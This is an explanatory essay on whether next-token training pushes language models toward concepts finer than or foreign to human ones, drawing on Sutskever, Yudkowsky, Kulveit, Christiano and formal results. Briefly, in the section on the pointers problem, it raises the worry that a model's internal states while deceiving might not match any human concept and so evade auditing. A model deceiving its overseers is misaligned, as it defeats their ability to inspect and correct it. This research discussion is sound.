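# Whether next-token prediction rewards latent variables finer than any human's

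## What is being asked, and how next-token training works

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Developers first train it on an enormous body of writing, nearly all of it by people, with the single objective of giving high probability to the piece that actually comes next. Chat assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT begin this way.

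A writer's mood or a patient's illness affects what gets written, sometimes without the writer knowing it. One view holds that a system which predicts text very well has to model such causes, including those the writers did not understand, and so may develop concepts that no person has. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) framed the issue as whether the difficulty of predicting internet text is capped at the level of human intelligence. The opposing view, called the anchoring view here, holds that training on text written in human concepts keeps a model's concepts close to human ones. At least one developer, Anthropic, relies on this view. *Claude's constitution* (2026), which Anthropic uses in training its Claude models, states that Claude's reasoning is expected to draw on human concepts by default, because human text plays such a large role in its training.

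### Tokens and the loss

The pieces of text are tokens. A token can be a whole word or part of one. For example, "jumps" may split into "jump" and "s" (*Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE*, 2025). For simplicity, the examples below treat every word as one token. At each position, the model gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), a model that has read "So long and thanks for" gives 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that".

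The training program then looks up which token really came next and takes minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it. The average of this number over a text of T tokens is the loss:

loss = −(1/T) × Σ log p(true next token | all the tokens before it)

If a model has read the first four words of "The doctor washed her hands" and assigns "hands" a probability of 0.2, the loss at that position is −log 0.2, or 1.61 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If further training raises the probability to 0.6, the loss falls to 0.51 nats. The reduction of 1.10 nats is the logarithm of 3, because the probability tripled, so a rise from 0.02 to 0.06 would reduce the loss by the same amount. If the probabilities of the other four words stay the same, the average loss over the five-word sentence falls by 0.22 nats.

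A model gets the lowest average loss when its probabilities match the real frequencies. Suppose "hands" follows in only 60 out of 100 such contexts and one other word follows in the remaining 40. A model that gives "hands" 0.6 then has an average loss of 0.67 nats. A model that gives it 0.9 averages 0.98, because its loss is much higher in the 40 cases where the other word follows. If nothing earlier in the text helps to tell the 60 cases from the 40, the remaining 0.67 is irreducible loss, which no predictor could remove.

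A model's probabilities depend on its weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network. Large models have billions of them. For each batch of text, the training program calculates how a small change in each weight would change the loss, then shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers it. The program repeats this procedure, called gradient descent, over the whole training set. Nobody has to label the text, because the right answer at each position is the token that actually comes next. Jurafsky and Martin describe two public collections: C4, with 156 billion tokens of English web text, and Dolma, with three trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code, books and social media. Developers don't specify which concepts the network should use. The network can use any internal quantity that raises the probability of the true tokens, whether or not people have a word for it.

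### Base models and post-trained models

A network trained only on next-token prediction is called a base model. The assistants people talk to have also gone through post-training, which Jurafsky and Martin divide into two stages. In instruction tuning, the model trains on example requests paired with good responses. In preference alignment, it trains to produce the responses that raters, usually people, have marked as better. Developers now also use reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

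Reinforcement learning on checked answers rewards a correct solution whether or not any person would have written it. So when a post-trained system finds a proof that no mathematician had found, next-token prediction may have contributed, but we can't tell how much from the proof alone. Base models are a cleaner test because they haven't had this later training.

Post-training does not appear to replace a model's concepts wholesale. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) note in *The Persona Selection Model* that researchers can usually take a tool fitted to break a base model's internal activity into separate features and apply it to the post-trained version with good results. This suggests that the post-trained model largely reuses the base model's features. They add that reused features may also be the easiest to interpret, in which case current methods would miss much of what is new.

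How a model uses its concepts can change more. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled many answers to each question, grouped those that meant the same thing, and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. When base models answered in a word or a sentence, their confidence matched their accuracy well. For example, they were right about 70% of the time when they were 70% confident. Instruction tuning with reinforcement learning systematically broke this match. A test of how well a model's probabilities track the world can therefore give different results before and after post-training.

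### Latent variables and finer variables

A latent variable is a quantity that affects what a text contains but that the text does not state. One variable is finer than another if the second can be computed from the first but not the reverse. Suppose a clinic's doctors sort patients into "healthy" and "ill", and each ill patient has one of two diseases, A or B, that medicine has not yet told apart. A variable with the values "healthy", "A" and "B" is finer than the doctors' variable, because anyone who knows its value can work out whether a patient is ill, but knowing that a patient is ill does not reveal which disease they have.

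The doctors' notes may still reflect the difference. Perhaps patients with A tend to mention stiff joints on the first visit and a rash on the third, while patients with B mention headaches and later a cough. A predictor that uses the early notes to separate the two groups will assign better probabilities to the later notes, even though no doctor wrote down the distinction. If the notes read the same for both diseases, separating the groups doesn't improve the predictions. The improvement depends on how well the early notes distinguish the diseases and how much the later notes differ between them.

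Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, put this kind of situation into a formula. Write x for the text so far, y for the next token and c for the latent variables. In their model of how text comes about, the true probability of the next token is

p(y | x) = Σ p(y | c) × p(c | x), summed over all possible values of c.

The right-hand side of this equation is a weighted average of what each hidden situation would produce next, with each situation weighted by how likely it is given the text so far. The paper's latent variables include a speaker's intent or tone, which the text may never state. Given enough data, a flexible enough network and successful optimization, next-token training converges on the left-hand side. The paper also proves that, under further conditions, the network's internal activity then approximates a linear transformation of the logarithms of p(c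 | x).

Although c is presented as standing for concepts that people can interpret, the equation does not require this. It works just as well if c includes the difference between A and B. More than one choice of c can also produce the same p(y | x), so perfect prediction does not by itself determine which variables a predictor uses.

### What "past human concepts" can mean

People who argue about whether models go past human concepts often mean different things. It helps to separate three of these meanings, though this is a working division and not an established classification.

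In the mildest sense, a "finer" latent variable is a better estimate of a variable that people already use. A model might predict from a patient's letters whether the patient is ill, and be right more often than any doctor. This would be a superhuman skill, but it would rely on the ordinary concept of illness.

A model could also split a human variable more finely, as when it separates A from B. Whether a split counts as finer depends on what it is compared with. *Asking without Telling* (2020) found that two early text-encoding networks, BERT and ELMo, held distinctions beyond the categories in standard hand-labelled datasets, such as one between large and small numbers. That distinction is finer than the datasets' labels but not finer than the concepts of the people who wrote the labels, since they already distinguish large numbers from small ones.

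The most foreign variable would be one that cuts across human categories. Suppose a model sorted the clinic's patients by some feature of their immune systems that grouped half of the A patients with half of the healthy ones. Nobody could compute either this variable or "ill" from the other. The model would lack the human concept only if it dropped "ill". If it kept both variables, together they would divide the patients more finely than "ill" does alone.

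*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives a mathematical result about two observers who make identical predictions about a pair of observations but explain them with different latent variables. Each observer's variable must account for everything the two observations have in common. The first observer can be sure that their variable is a function of the second's, whatever the second one uses, exactly when the first observer's variable can also be read off either observation alone. Temperature is the paper's standard example. In a gas at equilibrium, either of two distant regions reveals the temperature, and once it is known, the details of one region give no further information about the other. Any other variable that accounts for what the regions have in common must therefore determine the temperature, though it may also carry finer detail.

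Human concepts that behave like temperature are safe in this sense, but it is not obvious how many do. The theorem also assumes that both observers make the same predictions about the observations in question. A model that predicts better than people violates that assumption in the cases where we would most want the guarantee.

*The Pointers Problem* (John Wentworth, 2020) explains why this matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want. People's values mostly concern things they infer rather than sense directly, such as whether a stranger is happy. These are latent variables in a human model of the world. People want the stranger to be happy, not just to look happy, so an AI that relied on human estimates alone would pursue the wrong goal. But some human variables may match nothing in reality (Wentworth's example is a person who cares about the happiness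 of ghosts), and others may match nothing in the AI's own model. An AI that adopts the human model inherits its errors, while an AI that uses a better model may have no variables to which those values apply. How serious this is depends on how the AI's variables differ from human ones. Better estimates of human variables would help. If the AI splits human variables more finely, the human variables can still be computed, though someone has to find out how. If its variables cut across human categories and it keeps no human ones beside them, its model may contain no equivalent of the human variables. Inspecting models raises the same problem. Marks and colleagues discuss the worry that a model's internal states during deception might not resemble any human concept of deception, which would make auditing those states extremely difficult.

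### Rewarded, found, relied on

"Next-token prediction produces concepts finer than ours" combines three claims. The first is that the loss rewards a variable finer than the human one, meaning that a predictor with access to it would score better. The second is that training finds this variable, and the third is that the finished model uses it instead of the human one. Each claim could be true without the next one being true.

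Rewarding a model for finding a variable does not guarantee that it will, as studies of planetary orbits show. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on simulated orbits written as sequences of coordinates. It predicted the paths of planets accurately, even in solar systems it had not seen. They then trained it a little further on a small set of gravitational forces to see how it would extrapolate. It predicted these forces poorly, and the laws its predictions implied looked nothing like Newton's and varied from one slice of the data to the next. However, the loss may barely have rewarded Newton's variables, because Kepler's ellipses already predict orbits almost perfectly without any notion of force.

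In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace the failure to design choices. The original set-up cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave every bin an unrelated random code, so at the start of training, the codes for neighboring positions were no more alike than those for distant ones. When they fed in positions as continuous numbers and added noise to the training sequences, the network learned to fit ellipses. When they also limited it to the most recent positions, it developed internal representations of Newtonian force. The planets obeyed the same law of gravity throughout, so the differences came from how the network received the data and how many past positions it could use.

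For language models, Nakkiran and colleagues base their theory on the modest assumption that if a simple, easily learned adjustment would lower the loss, a base model will already have made it. This seems plausible and fits their calibration results, but it covers only what is easy to learn. A finer variable could lower the loss and still be so hard to extract from text that the model never learns it.

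A network may also find a variable without using it. Researchers test for a variable by fitting a probe, a simple function that tries to read it from the network's internal activity. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared probes with the models' own answers in six base models and their post-trained versions. In every model, probes were almost always right about whether a statement containing a negation was true, but the answers of several base models did not reflect this. Post-training largely fixed those answers. Probes also did well at identifying whether a person or an AI had written a German text, while the models' answers were often no better than chance and sometimes ranked the texts the wrong way round. But simple word-frequency counts did as well as the probes on this task, so a successful probe may show little more than that the information was in the text.

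Vafa and colleagues raise a related difficulty. When a probe can recover several variables from the same network, its success does not show which of them the network uses. In the clinic, a probe might recover both "ill" and the split between A and B from a model's internal activity. To find out which drives the model's predictions, an experimenter would have to change one while holding the other fixed and see whether the predictions change.

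## The argument that predicting a writer is harder than being one

A doctor can copy a test result from a screen, but someone predicting that result from the earlier notes needs to know some medicine. The argument that next-token prediction can lead a model to surpass the people whose writing it learns from rests on this difference. Its two best-known versions, both from the spring of 2023, come from Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his warnings about advanced AI.

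### The reality behind the text

In *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), the transcript of a conversation with Jensen Huang of the chipmaker NVIDIA, Sutskever argues that nothing can compress data really well without extracting the hidden regularities in it. This applies to next-token prediction because any predictor can serve as a compressor that stores likely tokens in few bits and unlikely ones in many. A token with a predicted probability of 1/4 takes about 2 bits and one with a probability of 1/1,024 about 10, so a lower loss means a smaller file. Sutskever describes text as a projection of the world. People's motives and circumstances leave traces in what they write, and a network has to represent those motives and circumstances to predict the writing. On this account, the more accurately a network predicts text, the more detailed its representation of the process that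 produced it.

Sutskever could point to an experiment from before the first GPT model, in which OpenAI trained a small network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One unit in the network came to track whether a review was positive or negative. This shows that prediction alone can produce a latent variable, but it was an ordinary human one that any reader of the reviews could have named. Sutskever also notes that networks trained only on text can tell that red is closer to orange than to blue. He explains that visual information leaks into text slowly, and that a network can read trillions of words, while a person hears perhaps a billion or two in a lifetime. A great deal of text can therefore make up for a missing sense, but the concept the network recovers here is still a human one.

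His most famous example is a detective novel. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone to reveal the criminal, and the next word to predict is the criminal's name. Suppose there are eight suspects. A predictor that has learned nothing from the clues gives each suspect a probability of 1/8, so its loss on that word is 2.08 nats. A predictor that works out the answer and gives the right name a probability of 0.9 has a loss of only 0.11 nats. The author didn't have to solve this puzzle, because they had already decided who the culprit was.

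The novel shows that prediction can reward reasoning, but novelists plant clues for human readers to follow, so solving the mystery takes no concept that people lack. The reward is also small. In a book of 100,000 tokens, predicting the name better lowers the average loss by about 0.00002 nats per token. A network that understood the plot would presumably predict many other words slightly better too.

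Sutskever put the general claim more strongly in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality that led to its creation, including people's thoughts, feelings and ideas. The word "means" is the weak point, because a model can sometimes predict well without that understanding. The transformer that predicted planetary orbits without Newton's laws used an easier method that gave nearly the same predictions. Understanding the underlying reality becomes necessary only when easier methods no longer predict well enough, and how soon that happens depends on the text.

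### Yudkowsky's examples

Yudkowsky's post consists mostly of examples of text that is easy to write but hard to predict. The examples show different things, and only some are relevant to concepts.

The first example in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* is a list of products of two primes, each followed by its factors. Whoever made the list could pick 101 and 113, multiply them and write "11413, 101, 113". The predictor sees 11413 first and has to find the factors. A predictor that can't factor, and spreads its probability evenly over the 143 three-digit primes, has a loss of log 143, or 4.96 nats, on the first factor (counting each number as one token). A predictor that can factor has a loss near zero. The task is difficult because of the order, since the predictor would only have to multiply if the factors came first.

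Hashes widen the gap between writing a text and predicting it. A hash function scrambles a piece of text into a string of fixed length, and for a good one nobody knows a practical way to get back from the string to the text. A writer can produce a line with a hash followed by its plaintext by picking a word, running the function and putting the result first. A model predicting the word would have to work backwards from the hash. Yudkowsky uses this to separate prediction from imitation, since a network that only had to produce realistic pairs could easily invent its own. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop training from human feedback, pointed out in reply that the imitator has this advantage only when it chooses its own example. If it had to complete a given text convincingly, it too would need the right plaintext for someone else's hash.

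These two examples refute the idea that a predictor never needs more ability than the writer, but we can learn little from them about concepts. The hidden variable is a prime number or a word, and people understand both but lack a fast method of finding it. Yudkowsky himself says that GPTs obviously won't find the factors when the primes are large. When a hash is common online, such as that of the word "password", a network can memorize the answer.

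Scientific results and news reports are more relevant here. A chemist who writes that a reaction had a yield of 34% is copying a number that the reaction produced. The yield depends on how the molecules interacted, which the chemist may not fully understand. If the methods section gives the solvent, the temperature and the catalyst, a predictor with a better model of the chemistry can make a better guess at the yield, even if no chemist shares that model's variables. Yudkowsky makes the same point about news stories, where a reporter can easily write down what happened next but perhaps no human would be smart enough to predict it.

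People may also spend hours or days polishing a text, but a model has to predict each token in a single pass through its layers. In Yudkowsky's example, a human can take an hour to write a rap battle that the loss rewards a GPT for predicting on the fly. Several people replied that humans improvise rap too. The model also does not have to compose the whole piece. By the time it predicts the last word of a verse, it has read the rest of the verse, including the rhyme that the word has to match. Still, a network with little time per token may need shortcuts that a writer with an hour does not. This would be a reason to expect different methods, though not necessarily finer variables.

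Yudkowsky also argues that predicting people's mistakes, as a model has to, is different from being prone to them. He compares the model to an actress playing someone she knows very well. She makes that person's mistakes on stage because she has correctly guessed which ones they would make, and her own thinking can be much better than the character's.

For example, suppose a student who never carries digits answers 47 + 38 with 75. A predictor that only computes correct sums puts most of its probability on 85 and does badly. One that allows for mistakes, but not for this student's particular mistake, spreads its probability over many wrong numbers and does only a little better. To put most of its probability on 75, a predictor has to infer from earlier answers that this student drops the carry. The student may not be aware of this, but a teacher would probably spot it, so the variable can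 be finer than the writer's own understanding without being finer than every human's.

Yudkowsky's extreme example is a person who makes up nonsense words. He imagines a mind that reads the first three, and perhaps the person's entire social media history, and gives the correct fourth word a probability of 20%. He does not say that GPTs are anywhere near this level, but he argues that identifying the speaker so exactly would be much harder than being the speaker, who can say anything at all. He adds that someone who can predict how a flint will chip does not do it by being like a flint. He uses this comparison to argue against the view that a model predicts people by becoming a general simulator of people and then choosing which one to run.

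The example of the actress also helps explain why a very good predictor might not look impressive. If it continues a game between two mediocre chess players, it should produce mediocre moves. One commenter on the post argued that a model trained only on human games would therefore learn human chess, however well it predicted, and that a program built to win would easily beat it. Another replied that texts often give the outcome before the events, so if the training games named the winner first, a user could get superhuman play from White by starting a new game with the statement that White wins. This doesn't quite follow, because "White wins" is also true of games in which Black blunders, and in human games a blunder may be the more likely explanation for the win.

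Sutskever similarly suggested to Patel that a user could ask the network what a person of great insight and ability would do, even if no such person exists. Because the network has learned how people's characteristics affect their behavior, it could extrapolate to a combination of characteristics it has never seen. He thought this would work "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree". Both proposals are ways to draw out ability that ordinary prediction would hide, so they can work only if the model already has that ability.

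### Case notes on a disease nobody understands

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares develop the scientific-results example in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). On a page titled *Aren't AIs only able to parrot back what humans say?*, they imagine a hospital report on a patient who becomes confused and shaky on the third day after admission. The next word gives the patient's blood ammonia level. A model assigns 70% to "elevated", 20% to "normal" and 10% to other words. The actual word in the report is "normal".

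The model's loss on "normal" is 1.61 nats, whereas its loss on "elevated" would have been only 0.36. Gradient descent then slightly weakens whatever in the network made "elevated" more likely and strengthens whatever made "normal" more likely. Yudkowsky and Soares write that after enough of this training, the model makes certain diagnoses better than most doctors.

One surprising result does not show that the model was wrong, however. If its probabilities match the real frequencies, the adjustments cancel out over many reports, and the loss can fall further only if something earlier in the report separates the patients with elevated ammonia from the rest. For example, the first day's notes might mention heavy drinking and a healthy liver. That would make alcohol withdrawal a more likely explanation, and withdrawal can cause confusion and tremors without raising ammonia. A model that learned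 to use this clue would predict better, but only by improving its estimate of a variable doctors already know about.

*The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, from the newsletter AGI Friday, gives a version that goes further and credits the idea to Yudkowsky and Soares. In this version, the disease is new and the doctors do not understand it at all. They write down that a patient farms bats and has a cough, and later that the patient has developed a fever. The doctors only have to record what happened, but a model that predicts "fever" from the earlier notes must have learned something about the disease that the doctors do not know.

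According to AGI Friday, a weak model will guess "fever" because coughs and fevers often appear together in text, while a model that keeps getting more accurate will at some point build a theory of the disease. The newsletter doesn't explain why a theory should be needed, but a simplified calculation suggests a reason. If the notes recorded only a few symptoms, a table of past cases would be enough. But 20 symptoms, each present or absent, can combine in 2²⁰ ways, or about a million, and most of those combinations will never appear in ten thousand sets of notes.

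Now suppose that having the disease changes how likely each symptom is, and that the symptoms are otherwise independent. A predictor then needs only 41 numbers: how common the disease is, and how often each of the 20 symptoms occurs with it and without it. It can estimate these from far fewer cases than the table would need, and make predictions for combinations it has never seen. The most compact way to predict the notes would use a hidden variable that no doctor has thought of, which makes this a small example of Sutskever's compression argument.

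Such a variable is still far from a theory of the disease, because it records which symptoms go together but nothing about a virus or how it spreads. Training would reward a deeper account only if the notes included things that account predicts better, such as which drugs work or who falls ill next. The model is also limited to what the doctors write down. If none of them asks about patients' jobs, the notes will contain at most indirect traces of the bats.

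Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement cites AlphaGo as evidence that models can surpass their human sources. AlphaGo learned from human games of Go and from self-play before it beat a world champion in 2016. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games and surpassed the top human players within three days. This is good evidence that gradient descent can find patterns people have missed, but weaker evidence that predicting human text can make a model surpass the people who wrote it. AlphaGo Zero was rewarded for winning, while next-token prediction rewards a model for giving high probability to what people wrote. If the human players all overlooked a strong move, self-play can still reveal it, but a predictor of their games should expect them not to play it.

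They claim only that training on human text is not a fundamental limitation, and they say they don't know whether language models will learn enough to automate science. AGI Friday likewise concludes that there is no clear ceiling, not that the models are already smarter than people.

### From a harder task to a different kind of thinking

Yudkowsky ends his post with the bolder claim that, as a mathematical truth, the task GPTs train on is harder than being a human. He concludes that it would be surprising if GPTs solved this different and harder task by thinking the way humans do. This step matters most for whether models develop foreign concepts, and it drew the strongest objections.

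Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, replied that the comparison does not work, because human brains are predictors too. A brain works partly to reduce the error in its predictions of sensory input, and this task has no ceiling either. Predicting the activity of the light receptors in a human retina would, in the limit, be as hard as predicting the internet. Kulveit gives the example of a friend who analyzed data from the Large Hadron Collider for the paper that reported the Higgs boson. To make sense of what appeared on the screen, the friend's brain needed a predictive model of huge numbers of particle collisions. Scott Alexander's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, on Astral Codex Ten, draws the same parallel between brains and language models.

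If both tasks are unlimited, which one is harder depends on the level of performance required at each. Predicting the internet almost perfectly is certainly harder than predicting one's surroundings well enough to live an ordinary life, but this compares near-perfection at one task with adequacy at the other. Kulveit finds it more realistic to compare GPT-4's performance at predicting text with a typical person's performance at the human task. He says the two are hard to rank, because people could not predict text as well as GPT-4 did and GPT-4 could not do what people do. Christiano guessed that reaching GPT-4's loss on text was probably much easier than reaching a human level on the human task.

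In Kulveit's view, what a system learns depends on the data it predicts, its architecture and the limits on its resources. Brains and GPTs both have limited computation, so they have to use it where it reduces error the most rather than predict everything perfectly. This can make a model's thinking more human-like or less, and the difficulty of the task does not determine which.

Kulveit applies this to the actress. Some of a person's errors are random, and predicting those would be like predicting lottery numbers, so a model with limited resources should not try. Others are systematic, and the simplest way to predict a systematic error is often to emulate the process that causes it. For the student who never carries digits, a predictor can get 75 by adding 7 and 8, writing down the 5, adding 4 and 3, and writing down the 7, without working out that the right answer is 85. The best predictor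 on this task would work much as the student does, and would have to do more only to recognize which kind of student it was predicting. Kulveit also says that the mind that guesses nonsense words would need so much data and computation that it belongs to philosophical thought experiments and tells us very little about GPTs.

A reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* raised a simpler problem. If the claim is that models will think differently from people, whether their task is different matters much more than whether it is harder. An example from Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten supports this. To predict where a line of text will break, one AI represents the relevant quantities along spirals in a six-dimensional space, then compares them by rotating the spirals. Nobody would describe their own thinking this way, yet a person could do the same job by counting letters, so a task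 need not be superhuman to produce a strange method. Alexander also notes that human neurons are even harder to interpret than artificial ones, so brains may use equally odd methods without our knowing it. Nor does a strange representation indicate a finer variable, since the spirals track ordinary quantities.

Christiano's main objection was that the difficulty of doing a task perfectly is a poor guide to a system that falls far short of perfection. He imagined a game of rock-paper-scissors in which each player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted with RSA, a standard cipher. Perfect play requires breaking the cipher, so in one sense the game is harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. But if a program trained on the game wins 33% of the time, it is doing no better than chance, and we learn nothing interesting about it from the difficulty of perfect play. Christiano agreed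 with Yudkowsky that GPTs are best thought of as predictors and should be expected to think in ways very unlike humans, but he doubted that the difficulty of the task was a good reason to think so.

The game also shows why a network learns nothing from some hard predictions. A program that cannot decrypt the move gives each option 1/3 and has a loss of 1.10 nats, while one that breaks the cipher has a loss of zero. But partly understanding RSA typically doesn't improve the prediction, so no small change to the weights lowers the loss, and gradient descent has no gradient to follow. Hashes and the products of large primes pose much the same problem. With the case notes, however, a model that notices the link between bats and fever lowers its loss a little, and it lowers it further if it then learns to tell mild cases from severe ones. Yudkowsky's post treats these examples as similar in spirit,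 but the argument is far stronger for the ones that reward partial progress.

### What survives

Yudkowsky replied to Kulveit that he wrote the post only to rebut a claim people had made to him. They had told him that AIs trained to imitate human text could never become smarter than the text, because they would have no use for abilities that humans lack. He agreed that the GPT task would not be harder than the human task if both were done perfectly, and said he had never meant otherwise.

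The argument resumed when readers later reviewed the post on the forum LessWrong. One reviewer said it defended a modest claim, that human ability is not enough to solve GPT's task, but concluded a stronger one, that the task is harder than being human. Another wrote that the conclusion was correct but the reasoning was invalid. A defender answered that the post was about the direction in which training pushes a model that has reached roughly human ability, since the loss still rewards improvement however far away perfection is. Another defender read "harder than being a human" as "harder than doing the task as well as humans do it", and added that this is true of practically every task, including chess and calculating the digits of pi. Yudkowsky confirmed that he had intended this reading.

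On that reading the claim is hard to dispute, and even the critic of the reasoning accepted that the objective keeps rewarding ability past the human level. But the claim then does not support the post's final step. If nearly every task has room above human performance, including the tasks that shaped human brains, that room cannot explain why a mind would think differently from ours. Any reason to expect foreign concepts has to come from differences between models and people in what they predict, how they are built and how much they can compute.

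The examples suggest where to look for such concepts. In the detective novel and the student's arithmetic, the hidden cause lies in a human mind, so a human concept may well be the best tool for predicting it. In the chemistry results and the notes on the new disease, the writer reports something that happened outside any mind, and the writer's concepts may not fit it. If the earlier text contains usable clues and partial progress improves prediction, the loss rewards a variable that the writers never had. A real model still might not find one. People who write about reactions and diseases usually record their own reasoning too, and Christiano asked whether a model's most useful reasoning might come from following theirs rather than from working out the causes independently.

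## The argument that human text keeps a predictor at human concepts

On the anchoring view, a person notices part of what happens in the world, thinks about it in the concepts they have, and writes some of those thoughts down. The words therefore depend on the world only through the writer. If that is right, training a model on the words does little to reward learning distinctions that no writer ever made.

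### World, mind, text

Suppose a gardener keeps a diary at a time when nobody knows that bees can see ultraviolet light. Two kinds of yellow flower in her garden look identical to her, though one kind has ultraviolet markings on its petals. She describes both in the same words. A model trained to predict her descriptions would gain nothing by telling the two kinds apart, because the markings don't affect what she sees.

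To put this generally, write w for the state of the world, m for the state of the writer's mind at the moment of writing, and x for the text so far. The claim is that

p(next token | x, m, w) = p(next token | x, m).

Given the writer's state of mind, m, the state of the world, w, doesn't improve a prediction of the next word. Two situations that leave the writer in exactly the same state of mind therefore give the same probabilities for the next word, however much they differ otherwise. For the same reason, a text can't carry more information about the world than passed through the minds of its writers.

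Researchers sometimes build this assumption into their models of writing. *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (2022) treats a text as the output of a speaker who picks each sentence based on what they believe and what they have already said. The speaker's beliefs are a latent variable, missing from the training data, and facts about the world enter the model only as things the speaker believes.

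Jan Kulveit and Rose Hadshar illustrate the same chain in *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* (2023) with Plato's cave, where people know the world only from shadows on the wall. They imagine a second cave, further from the world, where a GPT model can't see the shadows but listens to the people in the first cave and tries to predict their next word. They add in a footnote that a model also trained on images may have a periscope into reality, though they aren't sure this improves its grasp of concepts in language.

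Kulveit and Hadshar think GPT already learns a lot about people and reality by listening, and they don't use the picture to argue for a ceiling. The anchoring view adds the assumptions that the people in the first cave sort the shadows in their own way, and that a listener who learns only from their talk will come to sort them the same way. This is plausible because word choice follows the speaker's categories. The gardener writes "the yellow ones" whenever a plant fits her category, so a model needs something like her category to predict when the phrase will appear.

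### Where the chain is weaker than it looks

The equation assumes that the predictor knows m, but a model reading the diary has only the earlier entries. In September, the gardener writes down which plants have set seed. She has just looked at them, so the ultraviolet markings would add nothing for anyone who could read her mind, but they are useful to the model. Suppose half the plants have the markings and bees prefer their flowers, so that 90% of the marked plants set seed and only 30% of the others do. A model that can't tell the two kinds apart should predict seed with a probability of 60% every time. One that can work out from the June and July entries which plants are marked can predict 90% for those and 30% for the rest.

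Without knowing anything about ultraviolet light, the model could divide the plants in nearly the same way using a variable for "yellow ones that the bees like." The gardener might come up with this variable herself if she reread her diary, but it is already finer than the category she writes in. Even complete knowledge of her mind in June wouldn't make the variable redundant, because she keeps taking in new things from the world between entries.

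How much of a writer's mind can a reader recover? Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, prove an upper limit for a single utterance. They borrow an example from Wittgenstein, in which a builder shouts "Slab!" and means "Bring me the stone slab". With M for the intended meaning, U for the utterance and C for the context that speaker and listener share, they split the uncertainty that remains after reading the utterance into two parts:

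H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U).

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term on the right is ambiguity that remains even for a listener who was there. The second is what the context would settle and the words alone can't. If there are k possible meanings, the probability p of picking the right one from the words alone must satisfy

p ≤ 1 − (H(M | U) − h(p)) / log(k − 1),

where h(p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability p. For example, if four meanings remain equally likely after the utterance, the only value of p that satisfies this is 1/4. The limit applies to every possible way of representing the text, including that of a perfect learner with infinite data.

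A language model reading a long document usually has more information than this, because the context, as Cheng and Cotterell define it, includes the earlier conversation, which the model can read. When part of the context isn't reflected in the text, however, the model can at best average over the possibilities. Suppose that 95 out of 100 people who write a certain sentence are joking, and that nothing in their texts distinguishes the other five. An ideal predictor will treat each of the 100 as 95% likely to be joking, which is perfectly calibrated but wrong about the five who are serious.

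The mind's hiddenness therefore gives both sides some support. It makes facts about the world useful as evidence, but it also means many distinctions, fine and coarse, leave too little trace in the text for any predictor to recover.

Some text depends very little on the writer's concepts. If the gardener copies a number from her barometer every morning, the number passes through her mind, so the equation still holds, but her concepts barely affect what she writes. To predict tomorrow's number, a model needs to understand the weather, and understanding her would help little. The reaction yields and the case notes on a new disease in the previous section are texts of this kind. Training collections also contain server logs and program output, which no person composed. People still decide what to measure, and somebody needed a concept of air pressure to build the barometer, but the readings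 may vary with other things in the diary in a pattern that nobody has noticed.

A predictor can also model a writer's mind without using the writer's concepts. For the equation to hold, m has to be the writer's whole state of mind, including moods, habits and tiredness, and most people couldn't describe all of that in themselves. For example, the gardener's entries might get shorter and lose their adjectives a few days before she writes that she is ill. A predictor that tracks this pattern models only her mind, but it uses a variable she has no concept for, although a doctor or psychologist might well have a name for it.

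These gaps mean the argument fails as a proof, but they weaken it less as a forecast. As a commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* pointed out, the loss weights every token equally, so predicting "capital" after "the" counts as much as knowing which country Nairobi is the capital of. If most tokens are ordinary prose and few are barometer readings or seed counts, a network with limited capacity can reduce its loss more by learning the concepts people use in ordinary prose. How far this holds depends on how much capacity is left once the network predicts ordinary prose well.

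### Christiano's question

Even when a finer variable would help, copying the reasoning people have written down may be an easier way for a model to get good answers. In his reply to Yudkowsky's post, Christiano asked whether a model does its most useful thinking in order to predict what a human would say, or by predicting what a human would say.

A model of the first sort estimates what is likely to happen, using whatever variables work best, and then uses the result to predict the writer's words. A model of the second sort predicts what a person would write, one step at a time, and reaches the right conclusion for the same reasons the person would. Its useful reasoning consists of human steps, so it uses human concepts.

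Christiano proposed a way to test how much a model's forecasts depend on copying human reasoning. The test uses news stories whose outcomes the model hasn't seen, such as a strike at a port. One method is to ask the model directly whether the strike will end this week. The other is to have it predict what a person would write while thinking through the question step by step, and use that imagined person's conclusion as the forecast. If the second method gives better forecasts over many stories, a significant part of the model's ability comes from copying human thought. If the direct method gives better forecasts, the model has some understanding of the news that doesn't pass through human reasoning.

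Christiano expected each method to be smarter in some ways. The direct method draws on a lot of tacit knowledge that people lack about news stories, which is where one would look for finer variables. But for most economically important tasks, he thought that having models imitate human steps was the most useful approach, though he expected this to change eventually. In the limit, a model would be smart in order to predict people, and following their steps would give it only a tiny bit of extra computation. But he expected AI to transform the world well before it approached that limit, so for the period that matters most he considered the question empirical.

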